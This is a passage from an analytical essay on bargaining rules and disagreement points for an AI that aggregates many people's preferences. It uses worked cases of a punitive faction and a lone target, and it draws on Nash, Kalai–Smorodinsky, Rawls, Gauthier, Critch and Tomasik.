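Even a repaired theory might miss preferences that identify the target indirectly. A punisher could ask for an experience of suffering in circumstances that are strong evidence that the sufferer is the target. The punisher wouldn't have to mention the target's mind or the code that would simulate it, but only the target's real suffering would satisfy the wish. Blocking every such description might also block harmless wishes, such as a wish to spend time with a particular friend. The critic noted that this would do limited damage, because the second bargain could restore whatever both friends wanted. Whether an operator could block the indirect wish at all remained unresolved.

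Separating one person's experiences from another's is even harder if minds can merge. People alive today might become parts of larger minds, and someone might even want to turn themselves, or billions of copies of themselves, into suffering versions of an enemy. Kosoy replied that, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, only people alive when the AI starts have seats. That determines who takes part in the bargain but leaves the converted copies unprotected, since their pain would count as an experience the punisher had chosen.

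The fixed y leaves a similar gap for anyone who was never represented. The operator ignores only wishes about represented people, so a wish to hurt a newly created mind counts in both bargains. Kosoy accepted that people might fill their utopias with low-status inhabitants to dominate, and called this bad but still much better than extinction.

### Testing a filter on kindness as well as cruelty

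A designer can test a filter on invented cases in which the right answer is clear. The filter should stop the punishers and let the friend pay for the treatment. The table shows the Nash solution for both cases, and for a case in which the target has no seat but 600 bystanders sympathize with them.

| Wishes the filter removes | Punishment if the target has a seat | Punishment if only 600 bystanders object | Friend's money pays for |
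|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.9 | 5 | Treatment |
| Malice (Harsanyi) | 0 | 0 | Treatment |
| All wishes about others (Dworkin) | 0 | Undecided | Holiday |
| Wishes about represented people, in the first bargain only (Kosoy) | 0 | 5 | Treatment |

Harsanyi's filter gives the best results in the table, but those results depend on the AI recognising malice, which people would have a reason to disguise. Kosoy's procedure needs no judgement of motives and protects represented people well, as long as one person's experiences don't contain another's. The AI could combine the two by bargaining twice and also deleting any wish for an unrepresented mind to suffer. This combination passes all three tests, and it would stop the punishers from using copies, provided the AI treats a copy inside a punisher's experience as a separate mind. A designer should add the case of such copies to the tests,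 because Kosoy's procedure alone took the target from at least 0 to −4 in that case.

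## Choosing the bargaining rule

If a designer lets punitive wishes count, the amount of punishment depends on the rule that combines everyone's utilities into one decision. To isolate the effect of the rule, suppose the target has a seat and everyone dies if the talks fail, so the disagreement point is 0 for all 101 parties.

### One case under three rules

As calculated earlier, each unit of punishment adds 9 to the total, so choosing the outcome with the highest total gives s = 5. This rule leaves the target at −4 because it ignores whether anyone would refuse the outcome.

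Nash bargaining maximises (1 + 0.1s)¹⁰⁰ × (1 − s). At the maximum, a tiny increase in s raises the punishers' part of the product by the same percentage as it lowers the target's. For n punishers who each gain k per unit of punishment, that condition is

nk / (1 + ks) = 1 / (1 − s), which gives s = (nk − 1) / (k(n + 1)).

With n = 100 and k = 0.1, the punishment is 9/10.1, or about 0.89, and the target keeps about 0.11.

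The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution needs each party's largest possible gain. The target will refuse anything above s = 1, so the best deal a punisher can hope for is worth 1.1. The target's best is 1. Setting the fractions equal,

(1 + 0.1s) / 1.1 = 1 − s, which gives s = 1/12.

Everyone gets eleven-twelfths of their best outcome, and the number of punishers doesn't appear in the equation.

| Rule | Punishment | Each punisher | Target |
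|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 1.5 | −4 |
| Nash | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.08 | 1.01 | 0.92 |

The last row depends on what "largest possible gain" means. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) defines it as the most a player could gain if the other players were disregarded. Under that definition, a punisher's best outcome is 1.5, at full punishment, and the solution rises to about 0.31. If the AI found a way to make the worst punishment ten times as severe, the solution would rise to about 0.82, even though nobody expects the target to accept such a punishment. A designer who uses this rule should therefore measure possible gains only over deals that no party would refuse.

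### Why Nash multiplied

John Nash derived the product in 1950 from four axioms, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists. Pareto optimality requires the outcome to be on the Pareto frontier. Symmetry requires that parties in identical positions get the same. Scale invariance means that changing the zero or the unit of someone's utility doesn't change the outcome. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing unchosen options doesn't change the outcome either.

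The running case shows how these conditions lead to the product. Dividing each punisher's utility by 1.089 and the target's by 0.109, the amounts they get at s = 0.89, gives everyone 1 at that point and makes the total 101 at every level of punishment. In a larger problem where the parties could divide 101 units in any way they liked, their positions would be identical, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would give each of them 1. The real options are a subset of those divisions and include the point where everyone has 1, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the same choice. By scale invariance, the solution in the original units is also s = 0.89.

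Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) explains that this condition allows a person to lose when the set of options grows. Suppose two people could each get 1 if the other got nothing, and their best compromise gives each 0.75. A new option then gives one of them 1 and the other 0.7. Nash bargaining switches to it because 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75, so the second person gets less even though all the earlier options are still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution mixes the new option with others and gives both about 0.77.

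The disagreement affects how a legal limit on punishment would work. A ban on anything above s = 0.95 has no effect on the Nash result of 0.89. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, a ban on anything above 0.5 lowers a punisher's best possible outcome to 1.05 and reduces the punishment from 0.08 to about 0.04, even though 0.08 would still be legal.

Models in which people take turns making offers also support Nash's rule. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) reviews them while considering how distant civilisations with different values might compromise without any contact. If each round carries a small risk that the talks collapse, the agreement approaches the Nash solution as that risk approaches zero. This is a good reason to use the product if the AI is supposed to imitate a negotiation. It doesn't show that the result is fair, since the target ends up with 0.11 because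 it is alone and afraid of dying.

### What intensity can and cannot buy

As in the division of land between Ann and Ben, multiplying one party's utilities by a constant can change which option has the highest sum, but it doesn't change the Nash choice. If the target's utility were 100 − 100s instead of 1 − s, maximizing the sum would give no punishment instead of full punishment, while the Nash punishment would stay at 0.89. *FairFRESH* (2026), a paper on a system for recommending food to households, proves in general that rescaling leaves the Nash choice unchanged.

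Addition does worse in the running case if everyone's utilities are first put on a common scale, which is one proposed repair. If each person's scale runs from 0 at their worst outcome to 1 at their best, the target's losses shrink by a factor of five and the punishers' gains by a factor of only 1.5. Treutlein rejects normalisation more generally because it can leave a party worse off than with no deal. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players would each get 0 without an agreement, and adding their normalised utilities selects an outcome worth −1 to one and 3 to the other.

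Caring more about punishment relative to staying alive does change the Nash result. If the hundred punishers each gained only 0.01 per unit of punishment, they would get none. At 0.02 they would get about 0.50, and at 1 they would get 0.98. There is a limit, because the target always keeps more than 1/101 of the value of an unpunished life, however obsessed the punishers are. A lone punisher gets nothing unless one unit of punishment is worth more to him or her than being alive, and can never push it past 0.5. (All of this assumes that the AI knows what people really want. A punisher who can exaggerate has other options.)

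A more cautious party also gets a worse deal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) divides a pie between a risk-neutral person and one whose utility is the square root of their share. The Nash solution gives the risk-neutral person two-thirds of the pie. Similarly, a target with utility √(1 − s), who is more reluctant to risk a breakdown, would face a punishment of about 0.95 instead of 0.89. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the punishment would also rise, from about 0.08 to 0.15.

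### Numbers

Under Nash, the target's utility is 11/(n + 1) when the number of punishers, n, is more than ten, so doubling the faction almost halves that utility.

| Punishers | Sum | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Target's utility under Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 10 | Undecided | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
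| 1,000 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The Nash punishment also depends on the number of targets. If a hundred punishers wanted ten people to suffer equally, and each punisher valued the suffering of all ten at 0.1 in total, the punishment would be zero. If each punisher instead valued each victim's suffering at 0.1, it would be about 0.82 for each of the ten.

The survey on eternal punishment gives a rough sense of the real ratio of punishers to targets. Depending on the country, 11 to 25% of respondents met all its conditions. Suppose they all wanted to punish the same 1% of humanity, as strongly as the invented punishers do, and no one opposed them. Eleven punishers per target would then get a punishment of 0.08, and 25 would get about 0.58. People surely disagree about who the wicked are, so these figures show only that we can't assume the real ratio is below the threshold of ten.

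### Who counts as one party

If the designer gives the hundred punishers a single seat, the product becomes (1 + 0.1s)(1 − s). The product falls as soon as s rises above zero, so the bargain includes no punishment. Adding up the punishers' utilities before bargaining wouldn't help them, because 100 + 10s is 1 + 0.1s in different units.

Economists call a related result the joint-bargaining paradox. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, extend Nash's solution to coalitions and find that forming one doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where a deal needs everyone's agreement. The same choice arises in markets with one seller and several buyers. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the standard Nash solution includes each buyer's gain as a separate factor, and offers a version that multiplies the seller's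 revenue by the buyers' total gain.

A punitive faction therefore benefits from looking like many parties. In a parliament that gives one equal seat to every recognised religion or political movement, the hundred punishers secure no punishment of the target if they form a single movement. If they split into twelve sects with identical views about the target, the punishment is about 0.15, and with twenty sects it is 0.48. Weighting seats by membership removes the advantage of splitting, but a seat with a weight of 100 has the same effect as a hundred seats, so the punishment returns to 0.89.

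It seems better to count individuals and deal with the punitive wish directly, using one of the filters discussed earlier, than to merge people who share a wish. Merging treats a hundred copies of one opinion as a single opinion, so it would also merge a hundred people who oppose torture and reduce their influence simply because they agree. Somebody would then have to decide where one group ends and another begins. A designer who must work with groups can run the bargain several times with the groups merged and split. If the target's utility moves between 1 and 0.11, the choice of groups is determining the outcome.

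### Mild compassion

Counting individuals also lets weak sympathy add up, as it did when 1,000 bystanders with utility 1 − 0.01s protected a target without a seat. When the target has a seat too, 900 bystanders are enough to keep the punishment at zero, because their combined loss of 9 per unit of s and the target's loss of 1 balance the punishers' gain of 10. Each bystander cares only a little, and would accept less than a 1% risk that everyone dies to save the target from s = 0.89.

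Smaller numbers of bystanders reduce the punishment less than proportionally. With 450, half the number needed, it falls only from 0.89 to about 0.79, and with 800 it is still about 0.38. Addition has the same threshold, but it gives full punishment with 899 bystanders and none with 901. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky the bystanders have no effect, because the rule maximizes the smallest fraction of their best outcome that anyone gets, and even at s = 1/12 the bystanders get almost all of theirs.

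In the worst case based on the survey, there are 25 punishers for each target, and the other 74 people in every hundred could prevent the punishment if each lost about 0.02 per unit. This requires modest kindness, but that kindness has to extend to people who a quarter of the population thinks belong in hell.

### The case against Kalai–Smorodinsky

In the 2021 discussion where Vanessa Kosoy proposed bargaining twice, Kosoy worried that Nash bargaining might treat infamous people badly if millions wanted to hurt them. Kosoy thought Kalai–Smorodinsky looked better, unless enormous differences in what people stood to gain disrupted it. The running case supports both Kosoy's hope for Kalai–Smorodinsky and the concern about those differences.

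The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule protects a single target from a hundred punishers, but it also lets a single punisher impose some suffering on a hundred targets. Suppose one sadist with utility 1 + 0.1s wants everyone else to suffer. Addition and Nash bargaining both result in no punishment. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives s = 1/12 for everyone else, even with eight billion victims. If each unit of suffering were worth ten lives to the sadist, the punishment would rise to about 0.48.

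A party can also gain from having a favourite outcome that is far better for it than any it could share with the others. Suppose a recluse has utility 1 if everyone else dies and 0.01 if the others live. Giving every party an equal fraction of its maximum gain requires a lottery in which the recluse's favourite outcome has a probability of about 48%. With 101 other parties, Nash bargaining gives that outcome zero probability. In the extreme case, where one party can gain only if the others forgo their gains, *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* notes that Kalai–Smorodinsky holds everyone at the disagreement point, which here means that everyone dies.

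Treutlein objects that Kalai–Smorodinsky ignores how many people share a goal. If two players have the same utility function and a third has a different one, it gives the pair half of the surplus from cooperating, while Nash gives them two-thirds. Treutlein thinks the pair should get more because there are two of them. This seems right for dividing a surplus, even though Kalai–Smorodinsky protects the target by ignoring how many people share a goal.

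Equal fractions can also be wasteful when there are more than two parties. A bystander who doesn't care about the target has utility 1 at every level of punishment. The AI could give this bystander eleven-twelfths, like everyone else, only by making the bystander worse off for nobody's benefit. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives a three-person example in which everyone gets a half, although the third person could have 1 without making the others worse off. It also cites a proof that, with three or more parties, no solution is efficient, symmetric and monotone, where monotone roughly means that nobody loses when the set of options grows.

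The usual fix is to maximise the smallest fraction instead of making all the fractions equal. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) applies this formula to lending decisions that affect a bank, a loan applicant and a regulator. A lexicographic version then raises the second-smallest fraction as far as possible, then the third-smallest, and so on. Both versions solve the problem of the indifferent bystander, but not the problems of the sadist or the recluse.

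### Which compromises people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the product or the sum. They asked American adults to advise a local health department choosing among three proposals that affected three equally large groups. Each proposal would shorten waits or journeys, lengthen lives, or cut the cost of a medical visit. For example, one proposal would save two groups $101 each and the third group $1, while another would save every group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

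In some versions participants saw charts, including one that showed the sum as an area and one that showed the product as a volume. When the rules disagreed, in each version with charts between 145 and 165 of the 216 responses matched the Nash product, and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. Without charts the figures were 116 and 37. Participants also preferred the product to maximising the worst-off group's benefit, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, favoured the product even more strongly, but when both rules gave the same answer, in some versions it chose that answer only slightly more often than chance.

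The results without charts deserve some caution, because when the product and the sum agreed on the best proposal, only 56 of 132 responses picked it, compared with 44 expected from guessing. The two rules also agree most of the time. Moore and colleagues compared them on 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, a project that collected people's judgements about driverless-car accidents, and found that they differed in 89.

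The larger problem with applying the experiment to punitive bargaining is that every proposal in it helped people, and no group wanted another to lose. Someone who likes the Nash product for sharing medical savings might reject it on learning that it would leave a hated person barely better off than dead. The study also didn't test the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites some experimental evidence that people prefer results closer to that solution, which is less sensitive than Nash's to one side's bargaining advantage.

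In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe report that over 80% of participants judged a Nash outcome immoral in one scenario. Their evidence is hard to apply here because they discuss Nash bargaining together with Nash equilibria, in which each player makes the best reply to the others' choices. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone and can arise without anyone agreeing to it.

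### Recent uses in AI alignment

Researchers have begun to apply the Nash product to AI systems with many users. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests including either Nash welfare or the welfare of the worst-off group in the reward that trains a language model. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) uses Nash welfare as the goal for an algorithm that learns from several users' choices between pairs of options.

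*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) describes a method for writing statements on behalf of people who disagree. It chooses a lottery over possible statements that maximises the product of the participants' expected utilities. Such a lottery is in the core, meaning that no group could do better by taking control of its proportional share of the probability. In a small simulation, this held however polarised the participants were, whereas groups could increasingly improve on the statement with the largest total utility as polarisation rose.

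The core gives a lone target very little protection. The target is one party in 101, so its proportional share is a 1/101 chance of an unpunished life, worth about 0.01. Extending the core to harmful decisions is also difficult. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) shows that one version can violate an individual's fair share, and proposes another that respects it. Blair and Larson recommend using their statements to inform discussion, not as binding decisions.

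Adding up people's scores is still common. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, take a weighted sum as the ideal reward for plans that must suit several people. They found that merely rewording a travel plan changes the weights implied by language models' judgements. With eight travellers, these changes typically moved a plan's score by 14% of the normal spread between scores. They remove this instability by fixing the weights before scoring starts, but they still use a weighted sum.

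*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that includes both rules. It raises each person's utility to a power ρ, divides by ρ and adds the results. At ρ = 1 this is ordinary addition. At ρ = 0 logarithms replace the powers, which gives the Nash product, and at very negative values the worst-off person's utility determines the result. The paper applies the formula to a different problem, how accurately training data represent each person's preferences, and its main experiments compare ρ = 1 with ρ = −5.

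In the running case, ρ = −5 would reduce the punishment to about 0.30, and lower values would bring it close to zero. But these results depend on the units. If the target's utility were 100 − 100s, the target would seem to be the best off for most of the range, and maximising the smallest utility would allow a punishment of 0.99. Within this family, only the Nash product gives the same answer whatever units each person uses.

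## Setting what happens if there is no agreement

The previous section's comparison of bargaining rules assumed that everyone dies if the talks fail. Under a different assumption, the same rules can give the target an outcome far worse than death. An AI that only calculates what people would agree to may never carry out the disagreement outcome, but its designer still has to choose one.

### How the fallback moves the settlement

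Let p be each punisher's utility after a breakdown and t the target's. Nash bargaining then maximises (1 + 0.1s − p)¹⁰⁰ × (1 − s − t), and the same method as before gives

s = (9 + p − 10t) / 10.1.

If everyone dies, p and t are both 0 and the punishment is 0.89. Lowering the target's fallback by one unit raises the punishment by 0.99, so the target loses almost as much in the settlement as in the fallback.

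Suppose the designer starts each party from the worst outcome available to it, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the anti-utopia point. A punisher's worst outcome is death, at 0, and the target's is full punishment, at −4. Nash bargaining then gives a punishment of 4.85. Kalai–Smorodinsky does better, but not well enough. A punisher can now gain up to 1.5 and the target up to 5, so the equation is

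(1 + 0.1s) / 1.5 = (5 − s) / 5, which gives s = 1.25.

Everyone gets three-quarters of their largest possible gain, and the target ends up at −0.25, slightly worse off than dead.

| What happens if talks fail | Each punisher | Target | Nash punishment | Kalai–Smorodinsky punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Each party gets its own worst outcome | 0 | −4 | 4.85 | 1.25 |
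| Today continues, and the target is free | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Today continues, and the target is in the punishers' prison | 1.1 | −1 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| A lottery picks a dictator | 1.495 | −3.95 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| The two sides fight at even odds | 1 | −1.2 | 2.18 | 1.10 |
| Everyone's rights are respected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Fallbacks that need no theory of rights

A baseline of everyone's death is hard to manipulate, since a faction can't make being dead worse. But it gives people who don't mind dying a stronger bargaining position. If the punishers expected a reward in heaven, so that everyone's death was worth 0.9 to each of them, the Nash punishment would rise from 0.89 to 0.98 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky punishment from 0.08 to 0.33. If instead the target expected this reward and the punishers still feared death, there would be no punishment under Nash bargaining.

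Using the present state of affairs as the fallback seems more natural, and it protects a target who is free today. But it also preserves any existing persecution. In the prison row of the table, the punishers hold the target at a punishment level of s = 2, and each loses 0.1 by guarding the prison. Both sides would gain from a deal that made the guards unnecessary, but Nash bargaining lowers the punishment only from 2 to 1.99. The designer must also choose which day counts as the present, and a faction that knows the date in advance has a reason to lock the target up before then.

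The random-dictator point is the lottery that Yudkowsky rejected as a starting point after Cederborg's criticism. In the running case, the target would choose no punishment and any punisher would choose s = 5, so the lottery is on average as bad for the target as a certain punishment of 4.95. No deal could make both sides better off, so bargaining changes nothing. The winner may torture the others, even though the equal chances make the lottery look fair. If the winner could decide only about their own life, the target's fallback would be 1.

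The remaining candidate is open conflict. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, takes each side's fallback to be what it could expect from fighting for total control. If the punishers had an even chance of winning and imposing s = 5, and the fight destroyed nothing, the result would be equivalent to s = 2.5. In the table, the fight also has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, which reduces the Nash punishment to 2.18, partly because the target would rather die than lose. If the chance of winning depended only on the size of each side, a fight that destroyed nothing would be the same as the dictator lottery.

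### The trumpeter and the pianist

Philosophers have long argued about this choice, because every social contract theory has to describe people's situation before they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links the idea of a state of nature to what bargaining theorists call the no-agreement position.

In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) became one of the first philosophers to use bargaining theory for fair division. In his example, Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet in adjoining flats, and each disturbs the other. An arbitrator has to decide how often each may play.

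*Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Suppes, 1958) explains Braithwaite's method. The arbitrator first measures how much each musician likes the four possibilities of both playing, neither playing, and one or the other playing alone. The arbitrator then works out the relative advantage each could secure by competing for it, and recommends the arrangement that benefits both as much as possible while keeping that relative advantage the same. Braithwaite used the geometry of a parabola to derive a common unit for comparing the two men's utilities. Suppes admired the attempt but doubted that geometry would persuade the musicians.

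Matthew gets 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, attributes the difference to their preferences. Matthew would rather have both of them play at once than have silence, while Luke would rather have silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear if they fail to agree, which Rawls calls a threat advantage. Rawls adds that if Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether the violinist next door was playing, the method would let him play as often as he liked.

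Rawls concluded that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". People adopt principles of justice to avoid settling claims by force, as trial by combat does, so a theory of justice has to rank claims by something other than people's capacity to intimidate. Rawls thought that Braithwaite's method lacked a morally acceptable starting point and that bargaining theory couldn't supply one.

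Matthew has the advantage because he dislikes the noise less. He doesn't need to threaten anyone, and he would have the advantage even if he were a considerate neighbour. The hundred punishers also have an advantage without making threats when the target's fallback is −4. A designer who looked only for deliberate threats would find none, and the target would still end up at −3.85.

Rawls's own starting point is a choice behind a veil of ignorance, where people don't know their place in society, their talents or their values. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) discusses how Rawls later measured mutual advantage from an equal division of income and wealth. Rawls rejected people's present situation as the benchmark because luck has made property very unequal and because earlier injustice would affect the bargain. Equal wealth alone wouldn't protect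 the target from torture, but Rawls also gives everyone equal basic liberties. With equal wealth and equal liberties, all 101 people in the running case start at 1, and no one is punished.

### Removing gains made at others' expense

David Gauthier wanted to derive morality from bargaining between self-interested people, and at first he left the baseline, the point from which bargaining starts, outside his theory. In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, Gauthier (1979) describes the baseline as neither just nor unjust, then gives an example that shows the danger. The prosperous Purple People discover an island of destitute Green People, whom they could wipe out without risking serious retaliation. One Purple party, the Hobbists, argues that the baseline is whatever would happen without an agreement. The Purples would then do best to kill the Greens and take their resources, so they have no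 reason to negotiate. Gauthier thought this was wrong but saw no defence against it without a moral limit on the baseline.

Gauthier (1986) supplies that limit in *Morals by agreement*. He calls it the proviso, after a condition that John Locke placed on acquiring property. It forbids people to better their own situation by worsening someone else's, and Gauthier removes any such gains before the bargaining starts. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right constraints?* that Gauthier decides who has become better or worse off by asking what each person could expect in the other's absence.

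In the running case, the target and each punisher would have utility 1 if the other side weren't there. The punishers can rise above 1 only by making the target suffer, which the proviso forbids, so everyone starts the bargain at 1 and remains there.

Gauthier also had to explain why self-interested people would accept the proviso. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek, 1994) describes Gauthier's reply to the economist James Buchanan, who imagined two people each receiving some of a scarce good. Each can steal from the other and defend against theft, until they settle into a stable pattern. Both would gain from ending the conflict. Buchanan starts the bargain from that pattern, so the better thief keeps receiving part of the other's share after the stealing stops. Gauthier answered that the victim has no reason to keep handing over that part. Going back to theft and defence would hurt both of them,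 so the threat to do so is empty, and handing it over would encourage other people to steal before they bargain.

Gauthier's proviso protects people who can look after themselves much better than it protects people who can't, and this matters when there is a punitive faction. Suppose the target is disabled and would die without other people's care. If everyone else were absent, the target's utility would be 0, while the punishers' would still be 1. Starting from those utilities, Nash bargaining gives a punishment of 0.99, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives 0.5.

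Gauthier also lets people worsen someone's situation when this is necessary to avoid worsening their own. A punisher might claim this exception by saying that the target's freedom is itself an injury. Suppose each punisher has utility 1 if the target doesn't exist, and 0.9 + 0.1s if the target exists and receives punishment s. Setting s = 1 would return every punisher to 1 and leave the target no better off than dead. To rule out this claim, a designer would have to say that distress at another person's freedom doesn't count as becoming worse off, which means filtering preferences as well as setting a baseline.

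Torek points out that the proviso protects property less than Gauthier supposed. Punishers who want the target's land for their own use would have had it if the target were absent, so taking it isn't a gain from the target's presence. They could then offer the land back in exchange for punishment, as in the earlier trade.

### Boundaries as a baseline

Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, suggested looking for the baseline in the boundaries that already separate living things, such as skin, a garden fence or a national border. Critch (2022) argues in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that a fallback means little unless something protects it during the talks. People can walk away from a bad offer if they have a home to go back to and the other side won't follow them there. Social norms against threats and trespass make this possible, and so give each person a fixed disagreement point.

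The first question in Critch's procedure is whether a strong physical boundary separates the parties. If not, the second is whether they have a convention of respecting a weaker boundary. If they have no such convention, the third is whether they would have agreed behind a veil of ignorance to respect each other's boundaries. In the running case, respecting everyone's body would give all 101 people a fallback of 1 and lead to no punishment.

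A person's skin would not stop a powerful AI, so the target would have to rely on a convention or on the imagined agreement. That agreement might not protect the target. Someone behind the veil who knew that there were a hundred punishers and one target would have a 100 in 101 chance of being a punisher. If the two kinds of people's utilities are comparable, full punishment gives that person an expected utility of 146/101, or about 1.45, compared with 1 for respecting the target's body. Rawls's veil prevents this calculation because people behind it don't know the particular facts about their society, including how many punishers it contains. A designer who uses Critch's last question should hide those numbers too.

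Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Critch's essay, suggested that a breakdown need not end the bargaining. If the parties can't agree while respecting one boundary, the conflict escalates and they bargain again from a tighter, less comfortable one. A target who began by defending their home might end up defending only their body. The designer would therefore have to specify which boundary the AI will never let anyone cross.

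### The case for following power

Tomasik doubts that morality can determine the baseline. In Tomasik's view, "compromise bargains are necessarily weighted by power", however unfair this seems, because a group that expects to do well in a fight has no reason to accept less than it expects to gain by fighting.

In one of Tomasik's examples, deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in them, are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. If each side has an even chance and rates total victory at 100, each expects 50 from the race. An agreement to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, might be worth about 60 to each side. If the ecologists instead have an 80% chance of winning, the Nash solution gives them about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared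 with the 80 and 20 expected from racing.

Those gains exist because the two sides care most about different things. The punishers and the target disagree about a single thing, so they can gain from an agreement only by avoiding the waste of a fight. Tomasik acknowledges that parties with completely opposed goals gain nothing from compromise if they are indifferent to risk.

*A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2008) gives power even more influence. Two siblings are dividing an inheritance of ten euros. Going to court would waste seven euros on lawyers, leaving the stronger sibling with two euros and the weaker sibling with one euro. Nash bargaining and Kalai–Smorodinsky would split the seven euros equally, giving them 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics argue that the siblings could instead secure what they would get in court, then face the same choice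 over the remaining seven euros. If they would fight over that money with the same relative strength, repeating the argument gives the stronger sibling two-thirds of the whole inheritance. This is a theory of what people will agree to. Esteban and Sákovics apply moral judgement to the conditions that produced the result, and don't call the result itself fair.

A power-based baseline can protect the target, but only while the punishers are weak. If they had only a 1% chance of winning a costless fight, the punishment would be 0.05. Tomasik makes a similar point about a farmer who wants to bring back slavery. A compromise weighted by power would be almost entirely against slavery, because its opponents are so much stronger.

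### Who would enforce a moral baseline

A baseline of respected rights assumes that those rights have already been specified. Lehning's main objection to Gauthier is that the parties never agree to the rights they start bargaining with, although Gauthier describes the result as morals by agreement. Lehning suggests settling these rights in an earlier round of bargaining. That round would need its own disagreement point, so the designer has to make a moral choice at some stage.

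The designer could still include some punishment in the baseline. If a fair court would sentence a guilty target to s = 0.5, each punisher would start at 1.05 and the target at 0.5. Both bargaining rules would then leave the sentence unchanged, however many people wanted to increase it. This is one way to keep questions of guilt out of the negotiation, as recommended in the earlier discussion of retribution.

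Someone also has to stop the punishers from ignoring the baseline. They get 1 under it and 1.5 if they seize control and impose full punishment. If a failed attempt would leave them at 0.9, they would gain on average from trying whenever their chance of success was above one in six. If failure would still leave them at 1, any chance of success would be enough. The designer could instead give them resources in exchange for cooperating, but people would then receive more because they were able to fight.

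Tomasik's argument is strongest before the AI exists, when governments, companies and movements can still obstruct the project. Once an AI can prevent anyone from taking control by force, the expected result of open conflict depends on what the AI permits. The designer then can't use the balance of power to set the baseline, because the design has largely determined that balance. A faction that could block the project might still refuse to allow such an AI, and someone would have to persuade or outvote it.

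Gauthier claims that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable because it depends on ideology, history and unequal technology. That may be true of human societies, where the losers can resist when the balance of power changes. But an AI that permanently enforced a coerced settlement would leave them no chance to resist. The case for protecting the target must therefore rest on the target's moral claim, not on a prediction that the settlement will collapse.

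### How people respond to a worse fallback

*Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024) cites laboratory experiments by Anbarci and Feltovich, among others, as evidence that people with better disagreement payoffs secure more. It also cites studies in which people bargained more successfully after doing well at an unrelated task, although this didn't change what they would get if the talks failed. An AI that closely imitated human negotiators might copy the sense of entitlement this suggests, while one that calculated a Nash solution would not.

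Heinicke and colleagues tested what happens when one side can make a failure to agree much worse. Two players exchanged proposals for dividing 100 tokens, and each received a fixed amount if they didn't agree. In one version, player B could respond to a failure by "going nuclear", which devastated player A's payoff and seriously harmed B's own. In another version, B first had to activate this option where A could see it.

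A selfish player B would never go nuclear, because the players met only once and B could only lose by doing so. Standard theory therefore predicts that the option has no effect if both players are selfish and know it. But player A earned considerably less than in games without the option. Player B did not generally earn more, partly because some players did go nuclear. The option also led to more agreements in cases where the players would have had at least as much in total without an agreement.

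Player A lost even though player B usually gained nothing, which is worrying for anyone a punitive faction targets. Heinicke and colleagues explain the behaviour with a model of spite and impulsiveness, both of which would make such a faction's threat more believable. Their experiment involved small groups of tokens and no wish to see a particular person suffer, so it doesn't indicate how large the effect would be when a faction has that wish. Some theories go further and let each side choose its fallback for the damage it does to the other side's position. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* calls this feature suspicious, and a later section discusses it.

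### Worsening only the target's fallback

A designer can test a bargaining rule by lowering the target's fallback and changing nothing else. In the table, each punisher's fallback stays at 0.

| Target's fallback | Target's utility under Nash | Target's utility under Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| −1 | −0.88 | 0.71 |
| −2 | −1.87 | 0.44 |
| −3 | −2.86 | 0.11 |
| −4 | −3.85 | −0.25 |

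Both rules fail the test, although the target loses much less under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Choosing the highest total passes, because the total does not depend on the fallback, but it leaves the target at −4 in every row.

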